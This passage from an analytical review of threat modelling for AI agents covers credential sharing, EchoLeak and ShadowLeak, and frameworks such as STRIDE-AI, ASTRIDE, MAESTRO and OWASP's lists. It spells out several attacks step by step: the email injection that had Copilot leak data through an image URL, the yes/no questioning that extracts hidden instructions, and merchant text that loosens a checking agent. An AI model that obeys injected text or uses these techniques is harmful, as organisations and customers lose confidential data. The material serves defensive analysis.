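The foundation considers credential sharing between people and agents the most pressing threat to agent systems today, and describes it as "not a novel technical exploit but a widespread practice". The shared credentials include API keys, which are secret strings that programs use to log in. Members of its working group report private equity firms whose assistants log in as partners, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If a claimant disputes one of those decisions, the log will show the name of an adjuster who may never have seen the claim. The company will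 also find it harder to spot a stolen account, because the agent has already made the account's behaviour erratic.

Members of the group have also seen live systems where agents use stored tokens that last four months. A token is a temporary credential, meant to expire soon enough to limit what a thief can do with it. The foundation recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes. A thief could use a four-month token for about 17,000 times as long as a ten-minute one.

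These practices are partly due to haste. Identity teams say they get days, rather than months, to arrange access for agents, and reusing existing API keys is the easiest way to do it. The evidence is anecdotal. The foundation names no firms and gives no figures for how common these practices are, and it has an interest because it maintains identity standards that could replace them. The reports are still plausible, because lending an agent a password takes little effort.

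Its main recommendation is that agents have their own identities, linked to the people or organisations they act for. This would show whether the adjuster or the agent decided a claim. It would help less with the support assistant, which already has its own account. When an outsider's email causes the assistant to send the price list, the log correctly identifies the assistant but contains nothing about the outsider. To trace the disclosure, an investigator would also need a record of the text the assistant had read.

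A longer chain of agents can hide even more. In the foundation's example, a request goes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialised agent and finally to an outside service's agent. The last service may see only the name of the agent that contacted it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal internal information by sending an employee one email. They called the attack EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim published its findings in June.

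*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The email contained instructions phrased as a request to its human recipient, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts did not catch them. Later the employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. It followed the instructions and put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. Without the employee clicking anything, the browser tried to load the image, and the request carried the information to the attacker through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted.

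A conventional data-flow diagram would have included every stage:

| Data flow | Boundary it crosses | What a reviewer would normally ask |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider to mailbox | Internet to company | Is the message spam, or does it carry malware? |
| Mailbox and files to Copilot | None, if the diagram shows only network boundaries | May this employee read the material? |
| Copilot to the employee's browser | Microsoft's service to the employee's device | Does the answer reach the right person securely? |
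| Browser to a Microsoft service, then to an outside server | Company to internet | Is the browser allowed to contact this address? |

The outsider's text reached the mailbox from the internet like any email. More importantly, it then passed from the mailbox into Copilot's prompt, where it sat beside internal material and could affect what Copilot did with that material. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), which is Aim's own account, calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent.

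The attack used the employee's rights. Copilot could read the emails and files that the employee could read, and the outsider needed no account. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator could have prevented the attack by changing a setting.

Microsoft had clearly anticipated parts of the attack. Besides the filter for injected prompts, it removed outside links from Copilot's answers and restricted the sites from which the page could load images. The researchers got past each defence. A diagram would have helped Microsoft decide where to put these defences, but its arrows would not have shown that the author of an incoming email could choose what the browser sent out.

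An AI component can give an outsider access merely by reading and answering, as Copilot did in EchoLeak without much autonomy. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send emails on its own, and the browser sent the data. NIST's request excluded practices for retrieval systems that are not set up to act autonomously, so EchoLeak arguably falls outside it.

EchoLeak had a precedent, although Reddy and Gujral say that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher disclosed to Microsoft in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that case too, an email caused Copilot to retrieve sensitive information from the inbox, but the victim had to click a link to send it out, whereas EchoLeak required no click. EchoLeak also remained a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft reported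 no known attacks on customers.

Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 on a standard ten-point scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent when connected to a Gmail account. The agent itself sent the stolen data from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing.

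### Is the problem new?

There is a good case that these attacks aren't new. Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, and developers have defended databases against injected commands for decades. Ravia compares EchoLeak to a program with few privileges using a more privileged one to reach protected resources, which is a familiar problem on Unix systems. Li and colleagues describe attacks in which one agent manipulates a more privileged one as "classic confused-deputy vulnerabilities". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He says the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

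Some attacks on agents do not involve the model. Li and colleagues cite a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects models to a user's files and messaging apps. The flaw let an attacker run code on the user's machine after one click.

According to OpenAI's guide, the largest practical difference when organisations use traditional frameworks is how they should think about agents. The guide suggests treating an agent as an actor within the enterprise as well as a piece of software, but still recommends STRIDE and established catalogues of attackers' techniques.

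This advice works well for the support company. Suppose an analyst replaces the assistant on the diagram with an unvetted temporary worker who believes any persuasive letter and has the service account's rights. STRIDE's questions then lead quickly to all three paths, and the analyst can see them without special knowledge of language models.

Classical methods can find the problem once the analyst distrusts the agent, but the usual remedies work less well for an assistant than for a human worker. A company could teach the worker to recognise a suspicious letter, or take away her access. Training is less reliable for the assistant, and removing its access would leave it little it could do.

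Wallsten and Lam found that the most common position among respondents to NIST's request was to keep the existing frameworks and add to them. Respondents still treated agents as categorically different from both traditional software and chatbots, usually citing their combination of unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, persistent memory and multi-step action at machine speed.

Individual responses differ on what is new. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, accepts in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and surroundings, but says the model and the software built around it pose risks those controls were not designed for. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) regards access control and secure inputs as long-standing concerns, but sees a new challenge in software that interprets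 instructions instead of executing predefined ones. Anthropic names prompt injection, the poisoning of an agent's persistent memory and the supply chain for tools as attack surfaces specific to agents.

In May 2026, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-5. Respondents widely agreed that agents present novel security threats and that concern about these threats is holding back adoption. They also widely agreed that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting.

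Respondents' agreement that agents pose novel risks is weaker evidence than it sounds. NIST had asked for unique threats and said it was focusing on novel risks, so anyone who believed there were none had less reason to reply. Some respondents also had products to promote, and Wallsten and Lam note that several were pushing their own approaches to agent identity as the foundation for a standard. The agreement that old principles still apply may be a little more informative, because the request did not invite it so directly. But companies that have built their security around existing frameworks have reasons to want to keep them.

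### Which failures differ in kind?

The dispute is easier to settle by judging each assumption separately. An assumption fails in degree if an organisation can largely restore it with more work, or if the analyst can still use it as an approximation. It fails in kind if nobody knows how to restore it without stopping the agent from doing its job.

By this test, agents differ only in degree from earlier cases where a credential failed to identify one actor. People shared logins long before agents existed, and Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary already allowed a principal to have several users. A company can give each agent its own identity and short-lived tokens, but it will need better logs to find out whose text influenced the agent.

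The difficulty of listing paths also predates agents. No analyst could list every path through a large conventional program, and Harrison and colleagues proved in 1976 that some questions about what a system can reach have no general solution, so analysts have always worked with approximations. An agent makes these approximations coarser, and a very general tool can make them nearly useless, but a company can give the agent narrower tools.

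The gap between permission and authority is harder to classify. It has long existed for people. Conventional software often had spare permissions too, but it followed fixed steps that left most of them unused, whereas an agent may find uses for them during ordinary work. This is a large change, but probably still one of degree, because a company can match permissions more closely to each task and require approval for unusual actions. It cannot remove the gap completely without specifying every task in advance.

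The failure to separate data from instructions does seem to differ in kind. Li and colleagues call it "the latest and perhaps most severe instance" of a recurring challenge, and the cause is indeed old. But in earlier cases developers could usually restore the separation at a particular place in the code, as they did with parameterised queries. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably for a general-purpose agent that has to act on what it reads. Wallsten and Lam report that two of the responses cite attacks that were adapted to the defences in use and got past them more than 90% of the time. If someone finds a reliable method, this failure will also become one of degree.

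Until then, it makes the others worse. An outsider who can instruct the agent by email may send it along a path nobody listed, using permissions its task did not require, and leave a log entry under someone else's name. For this reason, Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and several security companies told NIST that agents need at least one layer of fixed rules enforced outside the model, where nothing the model reads can override them.

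## How have threat-modelling methods been extended to AI systems?

Researchers began extending the established frameworks to AI years before NIST asked what was new about agents. Some rewrote STRIDE's six categories for AI or added a seventh. Others divided an AI system into layers and listed the threats to each, or added the language model itself to the list of attackers. The choice of approach affects whether an analyst would notice the employee path, in which someone outside billing gets a customer record by asking the assistant for it.

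### Adapting STRIDE

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) presents STRIDE-AI, a method that starts from the assets a team produces while building and maintaining a machine-learning model. These include the raw data, the labels people attach to it, the validation data used to check how well training is going, and the trained model. In classical STRIDE, the analyst starts from a diagram of the running system and considers the threats to each process, data store and data flow.

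The analyst asks what each asset should do, what it must not do and how it could fail. This procedure comes from failure mode and effects analysis. Labels, for example, fail if somebody flips enough of them. Validation data can fail after a single change, if that change makes the error appear to rise and training stops too early. The analyst then identifies the security property each failure violates and the corresponding STRIDE category. Flipping labels violates integrity, so it counts as tampering.

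Mauri and Damiani try the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Devices at each station sign their measurements and send them to the energy company, which labels the training data and passes it to a separate platform. An attacker could tamper with the training data by inserting false measurements or flipping labels. The analyst can rule out false measurements, because they would lack a valid signature. But the signatures don't protect the labels, which the company adds later.

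The method also redefines security properties, such as confidentiality, for machine learning. Suppose the support company trains its assistant on old emails, including a complaint from a customer, Ann. Under this definition, the training data is confidential if an observer can learn no more about Ann's complaint from this assistant than from one trained with a random email in place of her email.

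This definition covers what a model reveals about its training data, but the support assistant looks up customer records only when somebody asks. The analyst could still find the employee path by treating the deployed assistant as an asset and deciding that it must not show records to people outside billing, but little in the method would lead the analyst to do this. The model in the solar example only outputs predictions, and in 2022 few companies were giving language models their own accounts.

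A separate framework with the same name, *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), keeps the data-flow diagram but redefines each of the six categories. The analyst marks where data enters or leaves a part of the system that behaves unpredictably, checks each of these points for the six threats, draws attack trees and chooses mitigations by risk score.

The new meanings suit attacks on models. They fit less well with the examples that classical STRIDE produced for the support company:

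| Category | New meaning | Earlier example | Does it still fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fake service poses as a trusted model | An outsider forges a customer's email address | No |
| Tampering | Someone poisons the training data or the model | An intruder edits an internal document | Only if a model trains on it |
| Repudiation | Nobody can trace an output to its source | An employee denies having asked for a record | Partly |
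| Information disclosure | Someone reconstructs training data by querying the model | A customer receives another customer's details | Only if the model memorised them |
| Denial of service | Requests exhaust the computing power | An outsider floods the inbox | Yes, if the assistant reads every email |
| Elevation of privilege | A prompt gets past the model's safety training | An employee outside billing gets a record | No |

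Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz write that in AI systems, elevation of privilege "manifests as jailbreaking rather than gaining root access". The employee outside billing doesn't need a jailbreak, because the assistant looks up records on request and its account has permission to do so. An analyst who used only the new meanings would therefore miss the threat that is easiest to find with classical STRIDE. Asking the old questions as well as the new ones would fix this. The framework's web tool also has a checklist based on OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, which includes models with excessive privileges. The framework handles the two mail paths better, since it explicitly covers instructions hidden in emails.

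### What the chatbot test measured

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their framework on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta. They wrote or collected 50 adversarial prompts, ten each of five kinds: direct jailbreaks, attacks split into fragments, manipulation of the context, role-play, and instructions hidden in retrieved documents. They ran each prompt three times and counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its job, disclosed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers classified the replies.

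The attacks succeeded 80% of the time. The researchers then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put tags around retrieved text to mark it as a customer's email. When they repeated the attacks, 15% succeeded.

This tests the mitigations. The threat model was the same in both rounds, so it can't explain the difference between them. Testing the threat model would have required comparing teams that used it with teams that used something else, to see which found more threats or chose better defences. Marking outside text as data is a standard defence that a team could easily choose without the framework. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also say their threat model correctly predicted that indirect prompt injection would be a critical risk, but prompt injection already topped the OWASP list they built into the framework.

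It isn't clear how well the mitigations worked either. Both apply to retrieved text, so they should mainly stop attacks that arrive in documents and emails. Yet the success rate of direct jailbreaks fell almost as much (from 70% to 10%) as that of hidden instructions (from 75% to 10%). Something else may have changed between the rounds, perhaps the system prompt. The figures also look rounded, since 15% of 150 attempts is 22.5. And the researchers don't report adapting their prompts to the new defences, as a determined attacker would.

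The test provides even less evidence about access. In one example, the chatbot replies to a malicious email by saying it has made the sender an administrator, and it lists users' passwords. But the researchers describe no tool for changing accounts and no user database behind the chatbot, so it may have made up both the change and the passwords. Their definition of success would count the reply either way.

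### ASTRIDE's extra category

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories unchanged and adds an A for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category includes prompt injection, poisoning of an agent's memory or context, subversion of its reasoning, and unsafe tool calls. The employee path stays under elevation of privilege, where classical STRIDE put it. The mail paths become easier to find because the analyst now has a category that calls for checking the assistant for injected text.

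The new category, A, overlaps with the old ones. STRIDE's categories mostly describe what an attacker achieves, whereas A describes how the attacker does it. In the document path, an outsider uses prompt injection to cause information disclosure, so the analyst could record the threat under either heading. The overlap matters little when a team is looking for threats, but it would complicate counting them.

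Bandara and colleagues also automate the analysis. Several vision-language models, which take images and text as input, examine a system diagram and list the threats to the system it shows. A reasoning model from OpenAI, gpt-oss, then combines the lists into one threat model. The researchers trained and tested the vision-language models on about 1,200 automatically generated examples of diagrams with their threats labelled, setting aside a sixth for testing.

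The evaluation consists of a plot of the models' error during training, a comparison of two models' answers before and after training, and an example of gpt-oss combining several answers. Before training, one of the models, Llama-Vision, found only a prompt injection threat in its example diagram. Afterwards it also found context poisoning and an unsafe tool call, and suggested mitigations for them.

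These examples show that the models learned to produce the kinds of threat in their training data, but not how often the models are right. Bandara and colleagues call the platform accurate, but they don't report what share of the threats in the test diagrams the models found, or how many false threats the models listed. They also don't compare the platform with human analysts or with the same models using ordinary STRIDE. They acknowledge signs of overfitting, since validation error stayed above training error and was sometimes about three times as large.

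A score on the test diagrams would have been of limited use, because the researchers generated those diagrams in the same way as the training ones, and a model could do well by learning patterns specific to the program that made them. The evaluation also does not isolate the effect of the extra category, which is the part of the work that an analyst could use without the software.

### Dividing the system into layers

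Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers STRIDE a good starting point but argues that it doesn't adequately cover poisoned training data, agents that behave unpredictably, or agents that influence one another. He finds similar gaps in five other established methods. His alternative is MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published in February 2025. It divides an AI system into seven layers:

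| Layer | What it covers | One of Huang's threats | In the support company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The core AI model | A hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour | The assistant's language model |
| 2. Data operations | Stored data and the software that retrieves it | Someone corrupts the retrieval process | Mailbox, documents and records |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A library contains malicious code | The software that runs the tool calls |
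| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | An attacker moves from one machine to another | The server that hosts the assistant |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Logs expose sensitive data | Records of prompts and tool calls |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the layers, including AI security agents | An attacker evades a security agent | The filter for injected instructions |
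| 7. Agent ecosystem | Applications where agents meet users and other agents | Someone manipulates an agent into misusing its tools | The inbox and the employees' chat window |

The analyst assigns each part of the system to a layer and works through Huang's list of threats for that layer. The seven lists contain about 50 threats. The analyst then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the container that runs an agent (layer 4), plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2) and so corrupts the next version of the model (layer 1). Finally, the team ranks the threats, plans mitigations and updates the threat model as the system changes.

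Of the five kinds of cross-layer threat Huang lists, the employee path best fits data leakage, in which sensitive data from one layer comes out through another. The customer record is in layer 2, and the employee reads it in layer 7. But every useful answer the assistant gives also moves data from layer 2 to layer 7. To tell the disclosure from an ordinary answer, the analyst has to compare who may open the records with who may question the assistant. Huang's steps don't include this comparison, although an experienced analyst might think of it.

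An analyst could also miss the mail paths, because the lists for the seven layers don't mention prompt injection by name. It appears later, as a risk of conversational agents that accept a wide range of inputs. The analyst could still find the mail paths through related entries, such as the manipulation of an agent's goals or the misuse of its tools.

A practitioner writing in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* says that most teams they have worked with read about MAESTRO, agreed with it and went back to their usual code scanners. Those scanners can detect a web address and a database connection, but not a chain of injected prompts. This is one person's experience, but it is plausible given that the framework has seven layers and 50 threats.

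### MAESTRO applied to payments

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) applied MAESTRO to the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google standard that lets an AI shopping agent pay on a user's behalf. The protocol uses signed documents called mandates to record what the user has authorised. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, also lets an agent complete a purchase after the user has left, within limits the user approved beforehand.

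The seven layers were not enough, so the researchers also recorded the attacker, the point of attack, the capabilities needed and the attacker's goal for each threat. They noted which of five deployment designs each threat applied to, because a threat that is serious in one design can be absent from another. For example, if the shopping agent and the merchant's agent get their tools from the same server, an attacker who controls that server can influence both sides of a purchase. The final catalogue contains 48 threats.

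One of their demonstrations combines three of these threats. A user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A smaller agent inside the shopping agent compares each proposed mandate with the user's request and should raise an alarm if the amount is too high. An update to the smaller agent's prompt has loosened this rule, so it now accepts a higher amount if the circumstances seem to justify it.

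A dishonest merchant writes in its catalogue that a $50 camera may need authorisation for up to $80, and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The shopping agent drafts a mandate for up to $80, payable to anyone, and the checking agent raises no alarm. The user sees the higher limit, accepts the merchant's explanation and approves the mandate. The merchant later charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid.

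Aviv and colleagues place the loosened prompt and the misleading catalogue text in the model layer, and the pricing tool's answer in the framework layer. An analyst who examined only the signed mandates would find nothing wrong, because the manipulation happens before anyone signs.

The catalogue also contains attacks that closely resemble the employee path. In one, a payments platform stores its customers' payment tokens without recording which merchant each token belongs to. A small merchant submits a rival's transaction reference, and the platform returns the token of the rival's customer. The platform is a confused deputy, and the attack would work even without a language model. In another, a merchant calls operations reserved for the service that issues payment credentials. The service answers because it checks which connection the call arrived on but not who made it.

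The researchers put the stolen token in the security and compliance layer and the reserved operations in the framework layer. In both cases, someone with a legitimate connection exceeds their rights. An analyst using MAESTRO therefore has to search several layers to find every such case.

### Treating the model as an attacker

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), published by the security company NCC Group, makes a simpler change. The analyst adds the language model to the list of possible attackers and considers everything it can reach. The company shouldn't give the model access to anything it wouldn't give an attacker, especially if the model handles text from outsiders. Here the analyst assumes that the model may act maliciously, whereas the temporary worker in the earlier analogy was only gullible.

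This approach quickly reveals a user's excess access. In Brauchler's first attack scenario, a model that compares financial records can read several users' data at a time. The ordinary interface shows each user less than that, but a user may be able to make the model fetch the rest. He uses "excessive agency" to describe models that can access resources beyond the scope of user accounts. In the support company, the analyst would ask whether an attacker should be able to open customer records, search internal documents and send mail. The answer is no each time, so the analyst would find all three access paths.

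Brauchler recommends limiting a model's capabilities according to the end user's access controls, and enforcing the limits with conventional software. Restricting the model's output is not enough. He describes a model that reads jokes and may only answer "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker submits a joke with an instruction to answer "funny" if the model's secret instructions begin with a letter from A to M, and "unfunny" otherwise. By repeating this with narrower ranges, the attacker can identify any letter of the alphabet from five reliable answers. In principle, an employee outside billing could extract a customer's record in the same way from an assistant that answered only yes or no.

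He suggests splitting the work between two models when handling text from outsiders. The model that takes the user's requests never reads the outside text. If its answer should include a summary of a product review, for instance, it leaves a placeholder. Another model, with no access to tools or confidential data, writes the summary, and ordinary code replaces the placeholder with it. An instruction hidden in the review can then change only the text the user sees.

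This would work well for an employee who wants a summary of a customer's complaint. It would help much less when the assistant has to reply to the complaint, because the model that can open records would never receive the customer's request. Brauchler accepts that the pattern doesn't solve the problem in general. He also expects that companies will rarely stick to the safest design, in which a model reads users' text and responds without access to anything else, because that design is too limited.

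Almost any useful agent can reach something a company would keep from an attacker, so the approach gives the analyst a long list with no indication of which items matter most. Brauchler supports the approach by reasoning about system designs and citing known attacks, but he reports no test of whether analysts who use it find more threats.

Aviv and colleagues, by contrast, assume that only users, merchants, developers or operators, and outsiders can have malicious intent. They treat a shopping agent as a surface that one of these parties operates or compromises, even though the protocol's specification lists every role played by a language model as a potential attacker. When an outsider sends an email containing a prompt injection, the analyst finds the same attack path under either approach. But when an employee asks an innocent question and receives a record by accident, an analyst looking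 for a malicious party may find nobody to put in the threat model, whereas an analyst following Brauchler has already listed the assistant.

### Comparing STRIDE with a MAESTRO catalogue

It is hard to say which of these methods works best. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) note in *ThreMoLIA* that researchers have no agreed benchmark for evaluating threat models, and plan to build one before testing their own method. Aviv and colleagues did make a direct comparison, checking how much of their payments catalogue a STRIDE analysis would reproduce. They also considered using ASTRIDE or the 2026 version of STRIDE-AI, but found no public materials for reproducing either analysis.

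The researchers chose STRIDE-GPT, a tool that has a language model produce a STRIDE analysis from a description of a system. They ran it once for each of the five deployment designs, using OpenAI's gpt-5.3. The five descriptions differed only in the section about the design, and they left out MAESTRO's terms, the catalogue's titles and any hint of how many threats to expect. The runs produced 124 threat scenarios.

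Another OpenAI model, gpt-5.5, then judged each of the 48 threats against all 124 scenarios. A full match had to cover the affected component, what went wrong, the effect on security and the relevant conditions. A partial match covered the core failure and its effect but missed or generalised some detail of the protocol. Several scenarios could jointly match one threat.

After one correction by the researchers, STRIDE-GPT had fully covered 19 threats and partly covered 13, or 32 of 48 in total. The researchers group the threats into five families:

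| Family | Example | Full | Partial | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | Catalogue text leads an agent to draft too broad a mandate | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Authority spoofing | A service accepts a call from someone in the wrong role | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | A look-alike tool receives an agent's requests | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| State binding | Someone uses a mandate twice | 3 | 3 | 3 |
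| Accountability | A marketplace's name hides the actual seller | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 19 | 13 | 16 |

The list of threats came from MAESTRO, so MAESTRO covers all of it by construction and STRIDE-GPT could at best have matched it. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that STRIDE misses a third of the threats that MAESTRO finds. MAESTRO would have faced the same disadvantage if the researchers had started from a STRIDE catalogue and checked how much of it MAESTRO reproduced.

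All 124 scenarios that STRIDE-GPT produced matched at least one of the catalogue's 48 entries, so it found no threat that the catalogue lacked. This is some evidence that the catalogue is broad, but a vague scenario can easily match something on a list of that length.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of who or what applied it. A research team produced the catalogue by studying the protocol closely, while an automated tool, STRIDE-GPT, produced the STRIDE results. A skilled analyst using STRIDE might have found more. But the researchers gave STRIDE-GPT the same definitions of the protocol's stages and security properties they had used, and they acknowledge that this may have increased the agreement. They ran the tool only once per design, so they can't say how much its results would vary.

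The true coverage could be higher than 67%, because the model used as judge may have overlooked some matches. The researchers checked every full and partial match by hand and downgraded only one, from full to partial, but they did not check the 16 misses in the same way. Two outside annotators examined those 16 threats, but only to decide whether each was valid and distinct from the threats STRIDE-GPT had covered. They didn't receive the generated scenarios, so they couldn't have spotted a match that the judge had overlooked.

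The judging model's assessments may also have been too lenient. The researchers used different models for generating and judging so that neither would assess its own output, but both came from the same company and may phrase threats similarly, which could bias the judging in the generator's favour. The manual check only partly addresses this, because the people who did it had also written the catalogue.

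The result also depends heavily on counting partial matches, since coverage falls to 40% with full matches alone. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) makes a broader comparison, scoring 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to AI agents, and coverage there also falls under a stricter standard. The highest-scoring framework, from an OWASP project on agents, gives at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats but direct and specific mitigations for only 14.5%.

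Aviv and colleagues group the 16 missed threats by family but do not name them individually. STRIDE-GPT missed only one of the nine threats in authority spoofing, which is close to STRIDE's own spoofing category. It did worst on accountability, where it missed four of seven. This is a little surprising because STRIDE has a repudiation category, but the catalogue's accountability family also includes less obvious problems, such as privacy rules that require a company to delete the evidence it would need in a dispute. STRIDE-GPT also missed four of the ten threats in the semantic family, which includes cases where several agents each do something valid but together exceed what the user wanted.

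The evidence is mixed on whether STRIDE-GPT finds threats in which a user gains excess access. It probably found the threat of a merchant calling reserved operations, because that threat falls under authority spoofing. The threat of a merchant obtaining a rival's payment token falls under accountability, a category in which STRIDE-GPT missed more than half of the threats.

A threat catalogue doesn't guarantee that a team will find the threats in its own system, either. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that uses their catalogue to check an implementation's code, compare different parties' data formats, and attack a test copy. They tried it on 18 combinations of a threat and a deployment design in their own testbed, and it detected 14 with all its checks switched on. It found poisoned context, the threat behind the merchant's misleading catalogue text, in two designs but missed it in a third,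 where several agents shared the work.

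## What do catalogues of AI attacks cover, and what do they miss?

STRIDE and similar methods give an analyst steps to follow, starting from a particular system. A catalogue lists attacks or weaknesses that people have already seen or thought of, usually with examples and countermeasures, and is the same for every reader. An entry on prompt injection applies both to the support assistant and to a translation tool that has no access to company data. The analyst has to work out that an injection could expose the support company's price list but would only make the translation tool produce a bad translation.

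Methods and catalogues complement each other, and some frameworks, including MAESTRO, contain both. STRIDE's six questions don't cover prompt injection, but an analyst can learn about it from any of the main AI catalogues. These include MITRE's ATLAS, a taxonomy by NIST, and two lists by OWASP, a non-profit best known for ranking the ten most serious risks in web software.

### Attackers' goals in ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy

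MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. ATLAS has two main levels. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Arora and Hastings (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, summarise twelve of the tactics in a line each. Five of them bear on access:

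| Tactic | Summary | Document path | Employee path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gaining unauthorised access to the AI system | Doubtful, since anyone may write to the inbox | No, since employees may use the assistant |
| Privilege escalation | Gaining higher-level permissions | No, since nobody's permissions change | No, for the same reason |
| Credential access | Stealing the system's credentials | No | No |
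| Collection | Gathering data in order to take it out | Yes, through the document search | Partly, since the assistant opens a record |
| Exfiltration | Transferring data to an external location | Yes, by email | No, since the record stays inside the company |

An analyst would recognise the document path from the last two tactics, and ATLAS also lists prompt injection as a technique. The employee path hardly appears. The three tactics that seem most relevant to it describe an attacker who obtains access or rights, but someone who uses a confused deputy never obtains the deputy's rights. An analyst could stretch "privilege escalation" to cover borrowed rights, as STRIDE's elevation of privilege does, but only with the employee path already in mind.

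Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make the broader criticism in *MCPThreatHive* that ATLAS describes threats as concrete actions, such as opening a file or a network connection, and does not naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning. This seems too harsh, since ATLAS includes prompt injection. It is fairer as a criticism of ATLAS's structure, which follows the stages of a break-in.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2, current edition 2025) is mainly meant to settle terms. It separates predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from generative AI, and sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Someone attacking a generative system may want to make it unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or get it to do something its developers forbid. The document path and the customer path are both indirect prompt injection aimed at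 extracting information. The taxonomy does not cover the employee who asks an innocent question about a customer, because she has none of these goals.

### OWASP's list for language-model applications

The latest list for language-model applications, by OWASP (2026), appeared on 3 August 2026. The entries describe weaknesses in applications, so they don't all require an attacker. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order:

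| Risk | What can go wrong | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal or confidential data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The system can do more than its job needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A component from outside is unsafe | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone manipulates the training data | 4 | 5 |
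| Unbounded consumption | Requests use up computing power or money | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People rely on false answers | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | The model reveals text that users should not see | – | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search that feeds documents to the model has flaws | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

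The 2025 edition had an entry on leaks of the system prompt in seventh place, which is absent under that name in 2026.

OWASP based the new edition on the views of hundreds of experts and on research into thousands of incidents, and the two don't always agree. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners' fears match the incidents closely for sensitive information disclosure but not for prompt injection. Successful injections may be rare, or victims may miss them because a log that names only the assistant's account doesn't record the email that steered it. The rise of excessive agency from sixth place to third also reflects practitioners' opinion that the threat has grown. The ranks are therefore a better guide to what specialists worry about than to how often each type of incident happens.

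### Excessive agency

Excessive agency is the entry closest to AI-induced access risk. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The definition applies whether the cause is an injected instruction, a badly written prompt or a poor model. The team can therefore examine what a wrong output could do without having to predict how the model will go wrong.

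OWASP traces the problem to one or more of three root causes. Excessive functionality means the agent has tools that do more than the job requires. A developer who wants an agent to read documents might choose a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them, or forget to disconnect an extension the team tried during development. Excessive permissions means a tool's account has rights it doesn't need in other systems, as when a tool that only reads a database logs in with an account that can also change it. Excessive autonomy means the system carries out high-impact actions without a separate check. In OWASP's example, a tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

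In another OWASP example, which closely resembles the employee path, a tool meant to read the current user's documents connects to the document store through a privileged account that can open everyone's. OWASP recommends carrying out each action in the requesting user's context, with the fewest rights needed. It also recommends that the system holding the data check every request, rather than letting the model decide what it may do. Together, these measures would close the employee path.

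OWASP's definition suits this example less well because it refers to whatever is causing the model "to malfunction". On the employee path, the model finds the right record and answers the question correctly, so a team that tested the assistant only for strange or manipulated behaviour would find nothing to fix.

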